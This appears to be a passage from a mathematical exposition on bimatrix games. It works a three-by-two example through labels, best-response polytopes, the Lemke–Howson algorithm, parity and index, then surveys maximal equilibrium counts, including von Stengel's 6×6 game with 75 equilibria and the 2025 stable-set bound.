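If the row player mixes rows 1 and 2, the column player's strategy y must give both rows the same payoff, so y = (2/3, 1/3). Both rows then earn 3, while row 3 earns only 2. The columns are equally good for the column player when 3x₁ + 2x₂ = 2x₁ + 6x₂, which gives x₁ = 4x₂, so x = (4/5, 1/5, 0) and y = (2/3, 1/3) form an equilibrium.

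Against y = (1/3, 2/3), rows 2 and 3 both earn 4 and row 1 earns 3. If row 1 is not played, the columns are equally good when 2x₂ + 3x₃ = 6x₂ + x₃, so x₃ = 2x₂ and x = (0, 1/3, 2/3). The pair (x, y) is therefore another equilibrium.

No equilibrium mixes only rows 1 and 3, for two reasons. These rows tie at y = (1/2, 1/2), where both earn 3, but row 2 earns 3.5 there. Column 4 also gives the column player a higher payoff than column 5 against each of these rows, so no mixture of them makes the column player indifferent.

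This method, called support enumeration, finds every equilibrium of a nondegenerate game, but it doesn't explain why this game has three equilibria rather than two or four. We can explain that by describing the same conditions geometrically.

### Labels

In 1974 Lloyd Shapley described equilibria in terms of labels, which are the numbers of the pure strategies. The labels of a mixed strategy x of the row player are the numbers of the rows that have probability zero in x and of the columns that are best responses to x. Similarly, the labels of a mixed strategy y of the column player are the numbers of the columns that have probability zero in y and of the rows that are best responses to y.

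For example, x = (1, 0, 0) leaves rows 2 and 3 unplayed, and the best response to it is column 4, so its labels are 2, 3 and 4. The strategy y = (1, 0) has labels 1 and 5, because row 1 is the best response to it and column 5 is unplayed. Together x and y have all five labels, so they form an equilibrium.

In general, a pair (x, y) is an equilibrium exactly when every label belongs to x or to y. If a label were missing, some player would be playing a pure strategy that is not a best response, which the best-response condition forbids. A pair with all the labels is called completely labelled.

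Labels also give a test for degeneracy. In a nondegenerate game with m rows and n columns, no x has more than m labels and no y has more than n, as von Stengel proves in the 2021 paper. A strategy x with k rows in its support has m − k labels for unplayed rows and, by nondegeneracy, at most k for best responses. A completely labelled pair needs all m + n labels, so x must have exactly m of them and y the other n. In the example, x needs three labels and y needs two.

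### Two polytopes

A polytope is a bounded region with flat sides, called facets, and corners, called vertices. Polygons in the plane and cubes in space are examples. We can build two polytopes from the payoffs so that each label corresponds to a facet.

Take a mixed strategy x and let v be the column player's best payoff against it. Neither column earns more than v, so 3x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ ≤ v and 2x₁ + 6x₂ + x₃ ≤ v. Dividing x by v turns both right-hand sides into 1. The rescaled strategies lie in a three-dimensional polytope P, given by

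- x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ 0, x₃ ≥ 0 (labels 1, 2, 3)
- 3x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ ≤ 1 (label 4)
- 2x₁ + 6x₂ + x₃ ≤ 1 (label 5).

The same rescaling of the column player's strategies gives a two-dimensional polytope Q:

- 3y₄ + 3y₅ ≤ 1, 2y₄ + 5y₅ ≤ 1, 6y₅ ≤ 1 (labels 1, 2, 3)
- y₄ ≥ 0, y₅ ≥ 0 (labels 4, 5).

These are the best-response polytopes of the game. A point has a label when it lies on the corresponding facet, where the inequality holds as an equation. Dividing any point other than the origin by the sum of its coordinates gives a mixed strategy. For example, the coordinates of the point (2/7, 1/14, 0) of P sum to 5/14, so it represents (4/5, 1/5, 0). If the point lies on a facet for one of the opponent's best responses, the opponent's payoff is 1 divided by the sum, here 14/5.

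The construction requires P and Q to be bounded. They are bounded if no payoff is negative and each player has a reply with a positive payoff to every pure strategy of the opponent. We can always meet these conditions by adding a large enough constant to all of each player's payoffs, which leaves the best responses unchanged.

P has five facets and six vertices, connected in the same way as those of a triangular prism:

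| Vertex of P | Mixed strategy | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | none | 1, 2, 3 |
| (1/3, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 2, 3, 4 |
| (0, 1/6, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 1, 3, 5 |
| (0, 0, 1/3) | (0, 0, 1) | 1, 2, 4 |
| (2/7, 1/14, 0) | (4/5, 1/5, 0) | 3, 4, 5 |
| (0, 1/8, 1/4) | (0, 1/3, 2/3) | 1, 4, 5 |

Q is a pentagon:

| Vertex of Q | Mixed strategy | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | none | 4, 5 |
| (1/3, 0) | (1, 0) | 1, 5 |
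| (2/9, 1/9) | (2/3, 1/3) | 1, 2 |
| (1/12, 1/6) | (1/3, 2/3) | 2, 3 |
| (0, 1/6) | (0, 1) | 3, 4 |

We can now find the equilibria by matching labels. The vertex of P with labels 2, 3, 4 pairs with the vertex of Q with labels 1 and 5. The vertex with 3, 4, 5 pairs with the one with 1 and 2, and the vertex with 1, 4, 5 pairs with the one with 2 and 3. These pairs are the three equilibria. The vertices (0, 1/6, 0) and (0, 0, 1/3) of P have no match, because no vertex of Q has labels 2 and 4 or labels 3 and 5.

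The two origins also match, since the first has labels 1, 2, 3 and the second has 4, 5 because neither player plays anything. This pair is called the artificial equilibrium, because the origins can't be rescaled to probabilities that sum to 1. No other completely labelled pair contains an origin. If x is not the origin, it gives some row positive weight, so y must have that row's label. The row is then a best response to y, so y can't be the origin either. The same argument works with the players exchanged.

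### The Lemke–Howson algorithm

In 1964 Carlton Lemke and Joseph Howson published an algorithm that starts at the artificial equilibrium and follows edges of the two polytopes to a genuine one. It first chooses one label, say label 2, that may be missing along the way. All the other labels must be present throughout.

We drop label 2 by raising x₂ from zero while keeping x₁ and x₃ at zero. This moves the point in P along an edge until another inequality becomes an equation. The inequality 6x₂ ≤ 1 does so before 2x₂ ≤ 1, at x₂ = 1/6. The point reaches (0, 1/6, 0) and gains label 5. In the game, the row player now plays row 2, and column 5 is the best response.

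Label 5 is now a duplicate. The point in P has it because column 5 is a best response, and the origin of Q has it because column 5 is still unplayed. The algorithm therefore drops label 5 in Q by raising y₅ until the inequality 6y₅ ≤ 1 binds at (0, 1/6). There the point picks up label 3, since row 3 is the best response to column 5.

Label 3 is now the duplicate, so the algorithm drops it in P by raising x₃. Labels 1 and 5 must stay, so x₁ = 0 and 6x₂ + x₃ = 1 still hold, and x₂ falls as x₃ rises. At (0, 1/8, 1/4), column 4 becomes as good as column 5, which adds label 4.

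Label 4 is now the duplicate, so the algorithm drops it in Q by raising y₄ while keeping 6y₅ = 1. At (1/12, 1/6), row 2 becomes as good as row 3, and the point gains label 2. That was the missing label, so the pair is completely labelled. Rescaling it gives the equilibrium x = (0, 1/3, 2/3), y = (1/3, 2/3).

In *lemke_howson*, the documentation of a routine in the QuantEcon software library, Oyama ran the algorithm on this game from the same starting label and reached the same equilibrium, also in four steps. The routine prints the probabilities as 0.3333 and 0.6667 because it computes with rounded decimals. Oyama warns that this rounding can make the routine numerically unstable. Using exact fractions avoids this problem.

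The fractions stay manageably short. Each vertex solves a system of linear equations whose coefficients are payoffs, zeros and ones. By Cramer's rule, its coordinates are ratios of determinants of such numbers. If the payoffs are nonnegative integers of at most b bits and the supports have size k, such a determinant has at most about k(b + log₂ k) bits. For ten strategies per player and ten-bit payoffs, that is about 133 bits. Every nondegenerate bimatrix game with integer payoffs thus has an equilibrium whose written length is polynomial in the size of the game.

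### Why the path must end at an equilibrium

We fix one label that may be missing and consider all pairs of vertices that have every other label. Some of these pairs are completely labelled. The others lack the chosen label, and since each pair has m + n labels counted with repetition, exactly one label appears twice.

A pair with a duplicate has exactly two neighbours. One comes from dropping the duplicate label in P, and the other from dropping it in Q. In each case the remaining labels determine a single edge, which has only one other end. A completely labelled pair has exactly one neighbour, because the only label we may drop is the chosen one, which belongs to only one of the pair's two vertices.

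These two facts rule out branching and cycling. When the path arrives at a pair with a duplicate, it came from one of the two neighbours and must go on to the other. It can't return to a pair it has already passed, because that pair would need a third neighbour, or to the artificial equilibrium, because that would need a second neighbour. Since there are finitely many pairs of vertices, the path must stop, and it can stop only at another completely labelled pair. Every completely labelled pair except the artificial one is a Nash equilibrium.

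This proves that every nondegenerate bimatrix game has an equilibrium. The proof uses only linear inequalities and counting, with no fixed-point theorem or limits. It follows the same logic as the walk through rooms and doors in Sperner's lemma, but this walk ends at an exact equilibrium rather than in a small region that may be near one.

In degenerate games, two inequalities can become equations at the same moment, which makes the next step ambiguous. One remedy is the lexicographic method, a tie-breaking rule that has the same effect as changing the payoffs by tiny amounts so that no ties occur. Oyama's routine also uses this method.

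The path never repeats a pair, and it also never returns to a vertex of P or of Q that it has left, which further limits its length. Savani and von Stengel (2015) give a short proof in *Unit Vector Games*. If the path left a vertex x of P and came back, x would occur on it with at least three different vertices of Q. Apart from the missing label, x lacks n − 1 labels, and all three vertices of Q would have them. Each label gives an equation, and these n − 1 equations determine a line. But a line contains at most two vertices of a polytope.

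Each step therefore reaches a new vertex in one of the polytopes. In the example this allows at most 5 + 4 = 9 steps, although there are 30 pairs of vertices.

### The parity argument

For a fixed missing label, the two facts about neighbours imply that all the pairs with every other label form separate paths and closed loops. Every pair on a loop has a duplicate label. Each path has two ends, and the ends are the completely labelled pairs, so the number of completely labelled pairs is even. One of them is the artificial equilibrium and the rest are the Nash equilibria, so the number of Nash equilibria is odd.

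How the pairs are joined depends on which label is missing. In the table below, "pure" is the equilibrium in row 1 and column 4, "1–2" is the one that mixes rows 1 and 2, and "2–3" is the one that mixes rows 2 and 3.

| Missing label | Path from the artificial equilibrium | Steps | Other path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | to pure | 2 | 1–2 to 2–3 |
| 2 | to 2–3 | 4 | pure to 1–2 |
| 3 | to pure | 3 | 1–2 to 2–3 |
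| 4 | to pure | 2 | 1–2 to 2–3 |
| 5 | to 2–3 | 4 | pure to 1–2 |

Almost every bimatrix game is nondegenerate, so a bimatrix game with randomly drawn payoffs has an odd number of equilibria with probability 1. The same is true of games with more players, though the proof for those games can't use polytopes.

Degenerate games can have an even number of equilibria. Suppose both players get 1 if they choose the first row and the first column, and 0 otherwise. If the column player gives the first column any positive probability, the row player must choose the first row, and then only the first column is a best response. If the column player always chooses the second column, the row player is indifferent, but giving the first row any positive probability would make the first column better for the column player. So the game has exactly two equilibria, in which both players choose their first strategy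 or both choose their second. Degenerate games can also have infinitely many equilibria, and changing a single payoff in the three-by-two game can produce this result.

Parity is a partial check on whether a list of equilibria is complete. If the game is nondegenerate and the list has an even number of entries, at least one equilibrium is missing. A list with an odd number of entries may still be incomplete, since it could be missing two.

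### The index

In the table of paths, no path from the artificial equilibrium ends at the equilibrium that mixes rows 1 and 2. Shapley explained why in 1974. Each completely labelled pair has a sign, called its index, and the two ends of every path have opposite signs.

The definition of the index uses a determinant, a number computed from a square matrix. The determinant changes sign when two rows trade places, and it is zero exactly when the rows are linearly dependent. In *A Stable-Set Bound and Maximal Numbers of Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games*, Ickstadt, Theobald and von Stengel (2025) combine the coordinates of x and y into one list of m + n numbers. For each label, in order, they write the coefficients of the inequality that holds as an equation, with every inequality in the form "less than or equal to". These coefficients form a square matrix. The index is the sign of its determinant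 if m + n is odd, and the opposite sign if m + n is even.

For the pure equilibrium of the example, the matrix is

| Label | Equation | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | y₄ | y₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3y₄ + 3y₅ = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −x₂ = 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −x₃ = 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 3x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ = 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | −y₅ = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Its determinant is 9, so the index is +1. For the artificial equilibrium, each of the five equations sets one coordinate to zero. The matrix has −1 along the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its determinant is −1, so the index is −1.

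There is a quicker way to calculate the index of a Nash equilibrium. The rows for unplayed strategies contain a single −1 each and drop out, up to sign. What remains are the matrices A′ and B′ of the two players' payoffs, restricted to the supports. If the supports have size k, then

index = (−1)ᵏ⁺¹ × the sign of det A′ · det B′.

For the equilibrium that mixes rows 1 and 2, det A′ = 3·5 − 3·2 = 9 and det B′ = 3·6 − 2·2 = 14. Both are positive and k = 2, so the index is −1. For the one that mixes rows 2 and 3, det A′ = 2·6 − 5·0 = 12 and det B′ = 2·1 − 6·3 = −16, so the index is +1.

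A pure equilibrium has k = 1, so both determinants are single payoffs. These payoffs are positive because the polytopes are bounded, so the index is always +1.

### Why the ends have opposite signs

Each move along an edge replaces one row of the matrix. Suppose the point travels in direction w from a facet whose inequality has coefficients a to a facet whose inequality has coefficients b. The other equations continue to hold, so w is perpendicular to the other rows. With those rows fixed, the determinant is proportional to the dot product of the changing row with w. Leaving the first facet decreases the left-hand side of its inequality, so a·w is negative. Approaching the second facet increases the left-hand side of its inequality, so b·w is positive. The determinant therefore changes sign when b replaces a.

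If the new label is the missing one, the path ends there, and the determinant has the opposite sign from the start. Otherwise the new label duplicates an old one. Exchanging the two rows with this label restores the original sign and puts the row that the next step must replace in the position of the missing label. Every step therefore begins with the same sign, so the two ends of the path have opposite signs.

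For example, the path for missing label 1 has two steps and starts at the artificial equilibrium, where the determinant is −1. The first step replaces the equation for x₁ = 0 with the one for column 4, which changes the determinant to 3. Exchanging the two rows with label 4 makes it −3. The second step replaces the equation for y₄ = 0 with the one for row 1, which gives 9, the determinant at the pure equilibrium.

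Half of the completely labelled pairs have index +1 and half have index −1. The artificial equilibrium has index −1, so the Nash equilibria with index +1 outnumber those with index −1 by exactly one, which is a stronger result than that the total is odd. For example, a nondegenerate game with q pure equilibria has at least q − 1 mixed ones, because every pure equilibrium has index +1.

The sign also gives each path a direction that can be determined from any point on the path, without knowing where it began. Savani and von Stengel call this a "directed parity argument" in *Exponentially many steps for finding a Nash equilibrium in a bimatrix game* (2004). The argument places the problem of finding an equilibrium in the complexity class PPAD.

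### Equilibria the algorithm can't reach

Every path from the artificial equilibrium ends at a Nash equilibrium with index +1. In a nondegenerate game with more than one equilibrium, at least one has index −1, so the algorithm can't find them all from its usual starting point, whichever label it drops. *Enumerating the Nash equilibria of rank 1-games* (2007) gives an example of this limitation even among games in which the sum of the two payoff matrices has rank 1, just one more than in zero-sum games.

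To look for more equilibria, we can start again from one already found and drop a different label. In the three-by-two game, this finds all three. Dropping label 1 leads from the artificial equilibrium to the pure one, and dropping label 2 leads from there to the equilibrium that mixes rows 1 and 2. Dropping label 1 again leads to the third.

Restarting does not always find every equilibrium. Von Stengel notes in *Computing Equilibria for Two-Person Games* that Shapley reported a game, due to Robert Wilson, in which the paths for all the labels together do not connect all the equilibria, so some remain out of reach however often one restarts. To be certain of finding every equilibrium, one has to test all supports or list all the vertices of the polytopes and match their labels.

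### How long the path can be

The number of steps is at most the number of vertices, which can grow exponentially with the number of strategies. In *Hard-to-Solve Bimatrix Games*, Savani and von Stengel (2006) constructed games with d strategies per player and proved that the algorithm takes exponentially many steps in d, whichever label it drops first.

The construction uses dual cyclic polytopes, which have the most vertices possible for their dimension and number of facets. A simple rule specifies which facets meet at each vertex, so one can place the labels so that the path visits exponentially many vertices.

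Support enumeration solves these games easily. Each has a single equilibrium, in which both players use all their strategies, so an algorithm that tries the full supports early finds it by solving two systems of linear equations. Savani and von Stengel therefore also constructed games with unequal numbers of rows and columns, where the equilibrium is hidden among exponentially many possible supports. On these games, support enumeration takes exponential time on average, and the Lemke–Howson paths are still exponentially long. Their 2015 paper simplifies the construction by giving one player a payoff matrix with a single 1 in each column and zeros elsewhere, so that one labelled polytope is enough to describe the equilibria.

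Other games are hard for support enumeration but easy for Lemke–Howson. Let each player have n strategies arranged in a circle. The row player gets 1 for choosing the same strategy as the column player, and the column player gets 1 for choosing the strategy after the row player's. All other payoffs are 0. In the only equilibrium, both players choose every strategy with probability 1/n. A search that starts with small supports reaches this equilibrium last, after rejecting exponentially many supports. The Lemke–Howson path adds one strategy at each step and reaches the equilibrium after 2n steps.

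The algorithm typically runs much faster on random games than in the worst case. Codenotti, De Rossi and Pagan (2008), in *An Experimental Analysis of Lemke-Howson Algorithm*, measured its running time on games with uniformly random payoffs and found that it grew roughly like a polynomial of degree seven. The running time grew only linearly when they modified the algorithm to abandon a path after a fixed number of steps and restart with another label. According to Oyama, they suggested a limit of ten steps. The modification can't help with the games from 2006, because their paths are exponentially long for every label.

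## Coordination games, a six-by-six game with 75 equilibria, and the largest possible number

A nondegenerate game with three rows and two columns can have at most three equilibria. Larger games can have far more, and the simplest example is a coordination game. Two players each pick one of the same n strategies, and both get 1 if their picks match and 0 otherwise, so each payoff matrix is the identity matrix.

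Against a mixed strategy y, row i earns yᵢ, so the row player's best responses are the strategies with the highest probability in y, all of which are in the support of y. The same holds with the players exchanged. In an equilibrium, each player's support therefore lies inside the other's, so both players use the same set S. Every strategy in S must be a best response, so each player gives all the strategies in S the same probability. Conversely, if both players mix evenly over any nonempty set S, each strategy in S earns 1/|S| and every other strategy earns 0, so this is an equilibrium.

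The game therefore has exactly one equilibrium for each nonempty set of strategies, or 2ⁿ − 1 in all. It is also nondegenerate, because all best responses to a mixed strategy lie in its support. For n = 3 there are seven equilibria:

| Strategies in use | Probabilities, same for both players | Payoff to each | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | +1 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | +1 |
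| 1, 2 | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 1/2 | −1 |
| 1, 3 | (1/2, 0, 1/2) | 1/2 | −1 |
| 2, 3 | (0, 1/2, 1/2) | 1/2 | −1 |
| 1, 2, 3 | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1/3 | +1 |

The best-response polytope of this game is the cube defined by 0 ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1 for each i. Each of its eight corners belongs to a completely labelled pair. The origin belongs to the artificial equilibrium, and the other seven corners give the equilibria in the table.

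### Quint and Shubik's conjecture

In *On the Number of Nash Equilibria in a Bimatrix Game* (1994), Quint and Shubik proved that an n × n game can have any odd number of equilibria from 1 to 2ⁿ − 1. They conjectured that no nondegenerate n × n game has more than 2ⁿ − 1. The paper appeared in a journal in 1997 as *A Theorem on the Number of Nash Equilibria in a Bimatrix Game*.

In a nondegenerate game, the number of equilibria is at most the number of vertices of a best-response polytope minus 1, because each vertex belongs to at most one equilibrium and one vertex belongs to the artificial equilibrium. In 1970, Peter McMullen proved how many vertices a polytope with a given dimension and number of facets can have. For n = 2 and n = 3, the maximum is 4 and 8, so a game has at most 3 and 7 equilibria respectively, which proves the conjecture for these sizes. For n = 4, the maximum is 20, which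 gives an upper bound of 19 equilibria, compared with the conjectured 15.

Hans Keiding closed this gap in 1997 by checking a list of all 37 combinatorial types of four-dimensional polytopes that a 4 × 4 game can produce. Two polytopes have the same combinatorial type if their vertices lie on their facets in the same pattern. McLennan and Park (1999), in *Generic 4 x 4 two person games*, proved the limit of 15 without the list, using lemmas that restrict which equilibria can occur together.

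In the same year, von Stengel's *New maximal numbers of equilibria in bimatrix games* (1999) refuted the general conjecture with a 6 × 6 game that has 75 equilibria, more than the conjectured maximum of 63. The 5 × 5 case stayed open until 2025, when Ickstadt and colleagues proved that the maximum is 31, as Quint and Shubik had expected.

| n | 2ⁿ − 1 | Largest number constructed | Upper bound from vertices |
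|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 15 | 15 | 19 |
| 5 | 31 | 31 | 41 |
| 6 | 63 | 75 | 111 |
| 7 | 127 | 151 | 239 |
| 8 | 255 | 383 | 659 |

Up to n = 5 the constructed number is the maximum. The entry for n = 7 comes from adding one row and one column to the 6 × 6 game. Both players' payoffs are 1 where the new row and column cross and 0 elsewhere in them. Each completely labelled pair of the old game gives two in the new one, one with the new strategies and one without, so 76 pairs become 152.

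### Polytopes with as many vertices as possible

A game with more than 63 equilibria needs polytopes with more than 64 vertices, so von Stengel started from polytopes with the maximum number of vertices. For a 6 × 6 game, these are six-dimensional and have twelve facets. The construction starts with twelve points on the curve (t, t², t³, t⁴, t⁵, t⁶). Their convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains them, is a cyclic polytope. Its dual has a facet for each of the twelve points and a vertex for each facet of the hull.

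We can describe a vertex of the dual cyclic polytope by a string of twelve bits, with a 1 for each facet that contains the vertex. Each string has six 1s and six 0s, but not every such string describes a vertex. The six 1s stand for six points on the curve, and these points span a hyperplane, the five-dimensional counterpart of a plane. They form a facet of the hull only if the other six points all lie on the same side of the hyperplane. The curve meets the hyperplane where a polynomial of degree six in t is zero, which happens for at most six values of t. The curve therefore meets the hyperplane only at the six chosen points, and it crosses the hyperplane at each one. So two of the other points lie on the same side exactly when an even number of chosen points lies between them.

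This gives the Gale evenness condition, which David Gale published in 1963. It requires every run of 1s between two 0s to have even length, but runs at either end of the string may be odd. The string 011011000011 satisfies the condition, and 011100111000 does not.

The number of vertices equals the number of such strings. Because there are six 1s, the runs at the two ends have either both even or both odd length. If both lengths are even, the string consists of three blocks 11 and six 0s, which can be arranged in "9 choose 3" = 84 ways. If both are odd, removing one 1 from each end leaves two blocks 11 and six 0s, which can be arranged in "8 choose 2" = 28 ways. The polytope therefore has 84 + 28 = 112 vertices.

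### Counting the equilibria of the six-by-six game

Both best-response polytopes of the game are dual cyclic polytopes with 112 vertices, and only the labels differ. The facets of P have labels 1 to 12 in order, while those of Q have labels 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5 and so on up to 12, 11.

A vertex of P belongs to a completely labelled pair if some vertex of Q has exactly the labels it lacks. Exchanging the 0s and 1s in the string of the P vertex gives the missing labels, and then swapping the two bits in each of the six neighbouring pairs gives the corresponding facets of Q. Such a vertex of Q exists if the resulting string also satisfies Gale evenness.

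This operation turns each pair 00 into 11 and each pair 11 into 00, and leaves 01 and 10 unchanged. Suppose a pair 01 occurs before the end of the string. Its 1 begins a run of 1s that must have even length, so the run continues through any pairs 11 and ends in a pair 10. The operation turns any 11 in between into 00, which breaks the run, so the vertex has a partner only if 10 immediately follows 01. For example, 01 10 11 00 11 00 becomes 01 10 00 11 00 11, which satisfies the condition. But 01 11 10 11 00 00 becomes 01 00 10 00 11 11, which fails because it has isolated 1s.

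So the strings that work are those made up of the blocks 0110, 11 and 00. A string with i copies of 0110 has 3 − i copies each of 11 and 00, for a total of 6 − i blocks.

| Blocks 0110 | Blocks 11 | Blocks 00 | Orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 20 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 30 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

That makes 63 strings. The runs at the ends of the string also allow strings that begin with 10 and end with 01. The eight bits in between must then consist of the same kinds of blocks, with four 1s and four 0s, and the same count gives 6 + 6 + 1 = 13 more strings. The total is 63 + 13 = 76 completely labelled pairs. Changing coordinates can move any one of these pairs to the origins, where it becomes the artificial equilibrium. The other 75 are Nash equilibria.

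The number of equilibria depends on the labels as well as the number of vertices. If Q had the same labels as P in the same order, a vertex would have a partner only if, with its string read as a circle, every run of 0s and every run of 1s had even length. Only 40 strings meet this condition, so the game would have 39 equilibria, fewer than the coordination game.

For even n, the same construction gives about 0.95 · 2.414ⁿ/√n equilibria, where 1 + √2 ≈ 2.414. The number of vertices limits the maximum to about 0.92 · 2.598ⁿ/√n. At n = 20, the construction gives 9,560,015 equilibria and the coordination game gives 1,048,575. The upper bound is 40,060,019.

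### The stable-set bound

Counting vertices overestimates the number of equilibria because not all vertices can have partners at once. Ickstadt and colleagues derive a better bound from the index. Suppose an edge of P joins vertices x and x′, and both belong to completely labelled pairs, with partners y and y′. Moving from x to x′ replaces one label, h, with another, g. Then y must have g but not h, y′ must have h but not g, and their other labels are the same. So an edge also joins y and y′. Moving from (x, y) to (x′, y) and then to (x′, y′) is a Lemke–Howson path with missing label h, and its ends have opposite index.

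Two vertices that belong to equilibria of the same index are therefore never neighbours. This means that the vertices for each index form a stable set, which is a set of vertices with no two neighbours. The two stable sets are disjoint, and they have equal size because each index belongs to half of the completely labelled pairs. The number of completely labelled pairs is thus at most the largest total size of two disjoint stable sets of equal size, a limit called the stable-set bound.

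All three vertices of a triangle are neighbours, so at most two of them can belong to completely labelled pairs. The polytope P of the three-by-two game is a triangular prism, whose six vertices are split between two triangles. The game therefore has at most four completely labelled pairs, and hence at most three Nash equilibria. Keiding's proof for 4 × 4 games had already used triangles in this way.

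For 5 × 5 games, the polytopes have five dimensions and ten facets. In 2017, Moritz Firsching classified all 159,375 types in which every two facets meet. These have 42 vertices, the maximum. Ickstadt and colleagues computed the largest stable set for each type, and none had more than 16 vertices. If either polytope of a game is one of these types, the game therefore has at most 32 completely labelled pairs and 31 Nash equilibria.

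The other polytopes have at least one pair of disjoint facets, and no complete list of them exists. Von Stengel and Vissarion Fisikopoulos began an attempt in 2015 that failed on this case. Such a polytope has at most 40 vertices. Each of the two disjoint facets is a four-dimensional polytope with at most eight facets, so Keiding's list of 37 types covers the largest ones. The 2025 proof applies the stable-set bound to each of the two facets. For 35 of the 37 types, at least four vertices of the facet can't have partners. If both facets are of these types, at most 40 − 4 − 4 = 32 vertices of the polytope can have partners.

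The exceptions are the four-dimensional cube, a polytope with 17 vertices that loses only three, and some facets with very few vertices. For a facet with few vertices, every completely labelled pair must have that facet's label in P or in Q. If the facet of P contributes at most 12 pairs, the facet of Q with the same label would have to contribute more than 20 for the total to exceed 32. A computer search through 1,142 further types showed that no such facet can contribute more than 20. Similar but longer arguments rule out more than 32 pairs in the other two cases.

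The bound also helps to explain the number 76. *Equilibrium Numbers in Non-Square Bimatrix Games* (Ickstadt, Theobald and von Stengel, 2026) examines the 36 vertices of the six-dimensional dual cyclic polytope that have no partner. It identifies non-overlapping triangles and tetrahedra among the polytope's faces in which at least 36 vertices in total must lack a partner, whatever the labels are. So no labelling of these two polytopes gives more than 75 equilibria. For 8 × 8 games, a nine-day computer search of all essentially different labellings also found none better than the swapped one.

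Other polytopes might give even more equilibria. The maximum for 6 × 6 games is between 75 and 111, and Ickstadt and colleagues conjecture that the cyclic construction is optimal whenever both players have an even number of strategies. They consider testing this by computer hopeless because far too many polytopes have the maximum number of vertices.

### Games with more columns than rows

The 2026 paper also determines how many equilibria are possible when one player has few strategies. With two rows and n columns, P is a polygon, and earlier work had found that the maximum is n + 1 if n is even and n if n is odd.

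With three rows, P is a three-dimensional polytope with at most 2n + 2 vertices, so a game has at most 2n + 1 equilibria. To reach this number, every vertex must have a partner. Neighbouring vertices then have opposite index, so the index alternates around each facet, which is possible only if every facet has an even number of sides. Ickstadt and colleagues proved that this condition is also sufficient. Each facet of such a polytope can be given one of three labels so that all three meet at every vertex, and the row player's payoffs are then easy to choose. Such polytopes exist for n = 3 and for every n ≥ 5. For n = 4, each of the five possible types has a triangle or a pentagon among its facets, and the maximum is 7 instead of 9.

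Their example with six columns has 13 equilibria:

| | **1** | **2** | **3** | **4** | **5** | **6** |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 1, 9 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 2 | 0, 4 | 0, 4 |
| **b** | 0, 0 | 1, 9 | 0, 0 | 0, 4 | 1, 2 | 0, 4 |
| **c** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 9 | 0, 4 | 0, 4 | 1, 2 |

The row player does best with a against columns 1 and 4, b against 2 and 5, and c against 3 and 6. If the row player uses only one or two rows, the column player answers with the matching columns among 1, 2 and 3. This gives six equilibria, as in the coordination game. If the row player uses all three rows, the column player gives probability 1/3 to one matching column for each row. There are eight ways to choose these columns, and seven of them give equilibria. For instance, if the column player uses columns 1, 2 and 6, the row player's probabilities are (2/5, 2/5, 1/5). Each of these columns then gives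 the column player 3.6, and no other column gives more than 3.2. Columns 1, 2 and 3 fail because the row player would have to mix evenly, and the column player would then prefer columns 4, 5 and 6, which each give 10/3 instead of 3.

A 4 × 5 game has at most 17 equilibria, although its smaller polytope can have 27 vertices. The stable-set bound left 39 possible types for one polytope and 68 for the other. A computer then checked every pair of types under all 362,880 assignments of the nine labels.

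If the number of rows d is fixed and the number of columns n grows, the fraction of vertices that the cyclic construction leaves unused is of order 1/n. In a 4 × 100 game, 5,200 of the 5,252 vertices have partners. The maximum number of equilibria then grows like n^⌊d/2⌋, which is polynomial in n. It can grow exponentially only if both players have many strategies.

### Nearly zero-sum games with many equilibria

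A nondegenerate zero-sum game has only one equilibrium, so games close to zero-sum might also have few. One measure of closeness is the rank of A + B, which is 0 for a zero-sum game and 1 if A + B is not zero but all its rows are multiples of a single row. In *Games of fixed rank* (2010), Kannan and Theobald constructed d × d games of rank 1 with 2d − 1 equilibria and asked whether the number of equilibria in such games is always bounded by a polynomial in d.

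It isn't. von Stengel (2012), in *Rank-1 Games With Exponentially Many Nash Equilibria*, gave n × n games of rank 1 with 2ⁿ − 1 equilibria. For n = 3 the row player's payoffs can be

| | **1** | **2** | **3** |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 6 | 18 |
| **2** | 0 | 9 | 54 |
| **3** | 0 | 0 | 81 |

and the column player's payoff matrix is the same table with rows and columns exchanged. The sum of the two matrices has rows (2, 6, 18), (6, 18, 54) and (18, 54, 162), which are all multiples of (1, 3, 9).

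As in the coordination game, every nonempty set S supports exactly one equilibrium, in which both players use the same mixed strategy. We can find it by fixing a payoff u and solving the rows in S from last to first, since each row adds one new unknown. With all three strategies and u = 81, row 3 gives 81y₃ = 81, so y₃ = 1. Row 2 gives 9y₂ + 54 = 81, so y₂ = 3, and row 1 gives y₁ + 18 + 18 = 81, so y₁ = 45. Dividing by their sum, 49, gives the probabilities 45/49, 3/49 and 1/49. The payoffs increase so steeply that the unknowns are always positive and strategies outside S are never best responses.

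Adsul and colleagues proved in 2011 that finding one equilibrium of a rank-1 game takes polynomial time, so this can be easy even when the game has exponentially many equilibria. Von Stengel left open whether a nondegenerate rank-1 game can have more than 2ⁿ equilibria.

### Random games

Games with random payoffs have fewer equilibria on average than the carefully designed cyclic games. McLennan and Berg (2005), in *Asymptotic expected number of Nash equilibria of two-player normal form games*, calculated the average number when all payoffs are independent draws from a normal distribution. The average number with support size k is the product of three factors. The first is the number of pairs of supports, which is the square of "n choose k". The second is the chance, 1/4ᵏ⁻¹, that the two systems of linear equations for a given pair both have solutions with only positive probabilities. The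 third is the chance that no strategy outside the supports does better.

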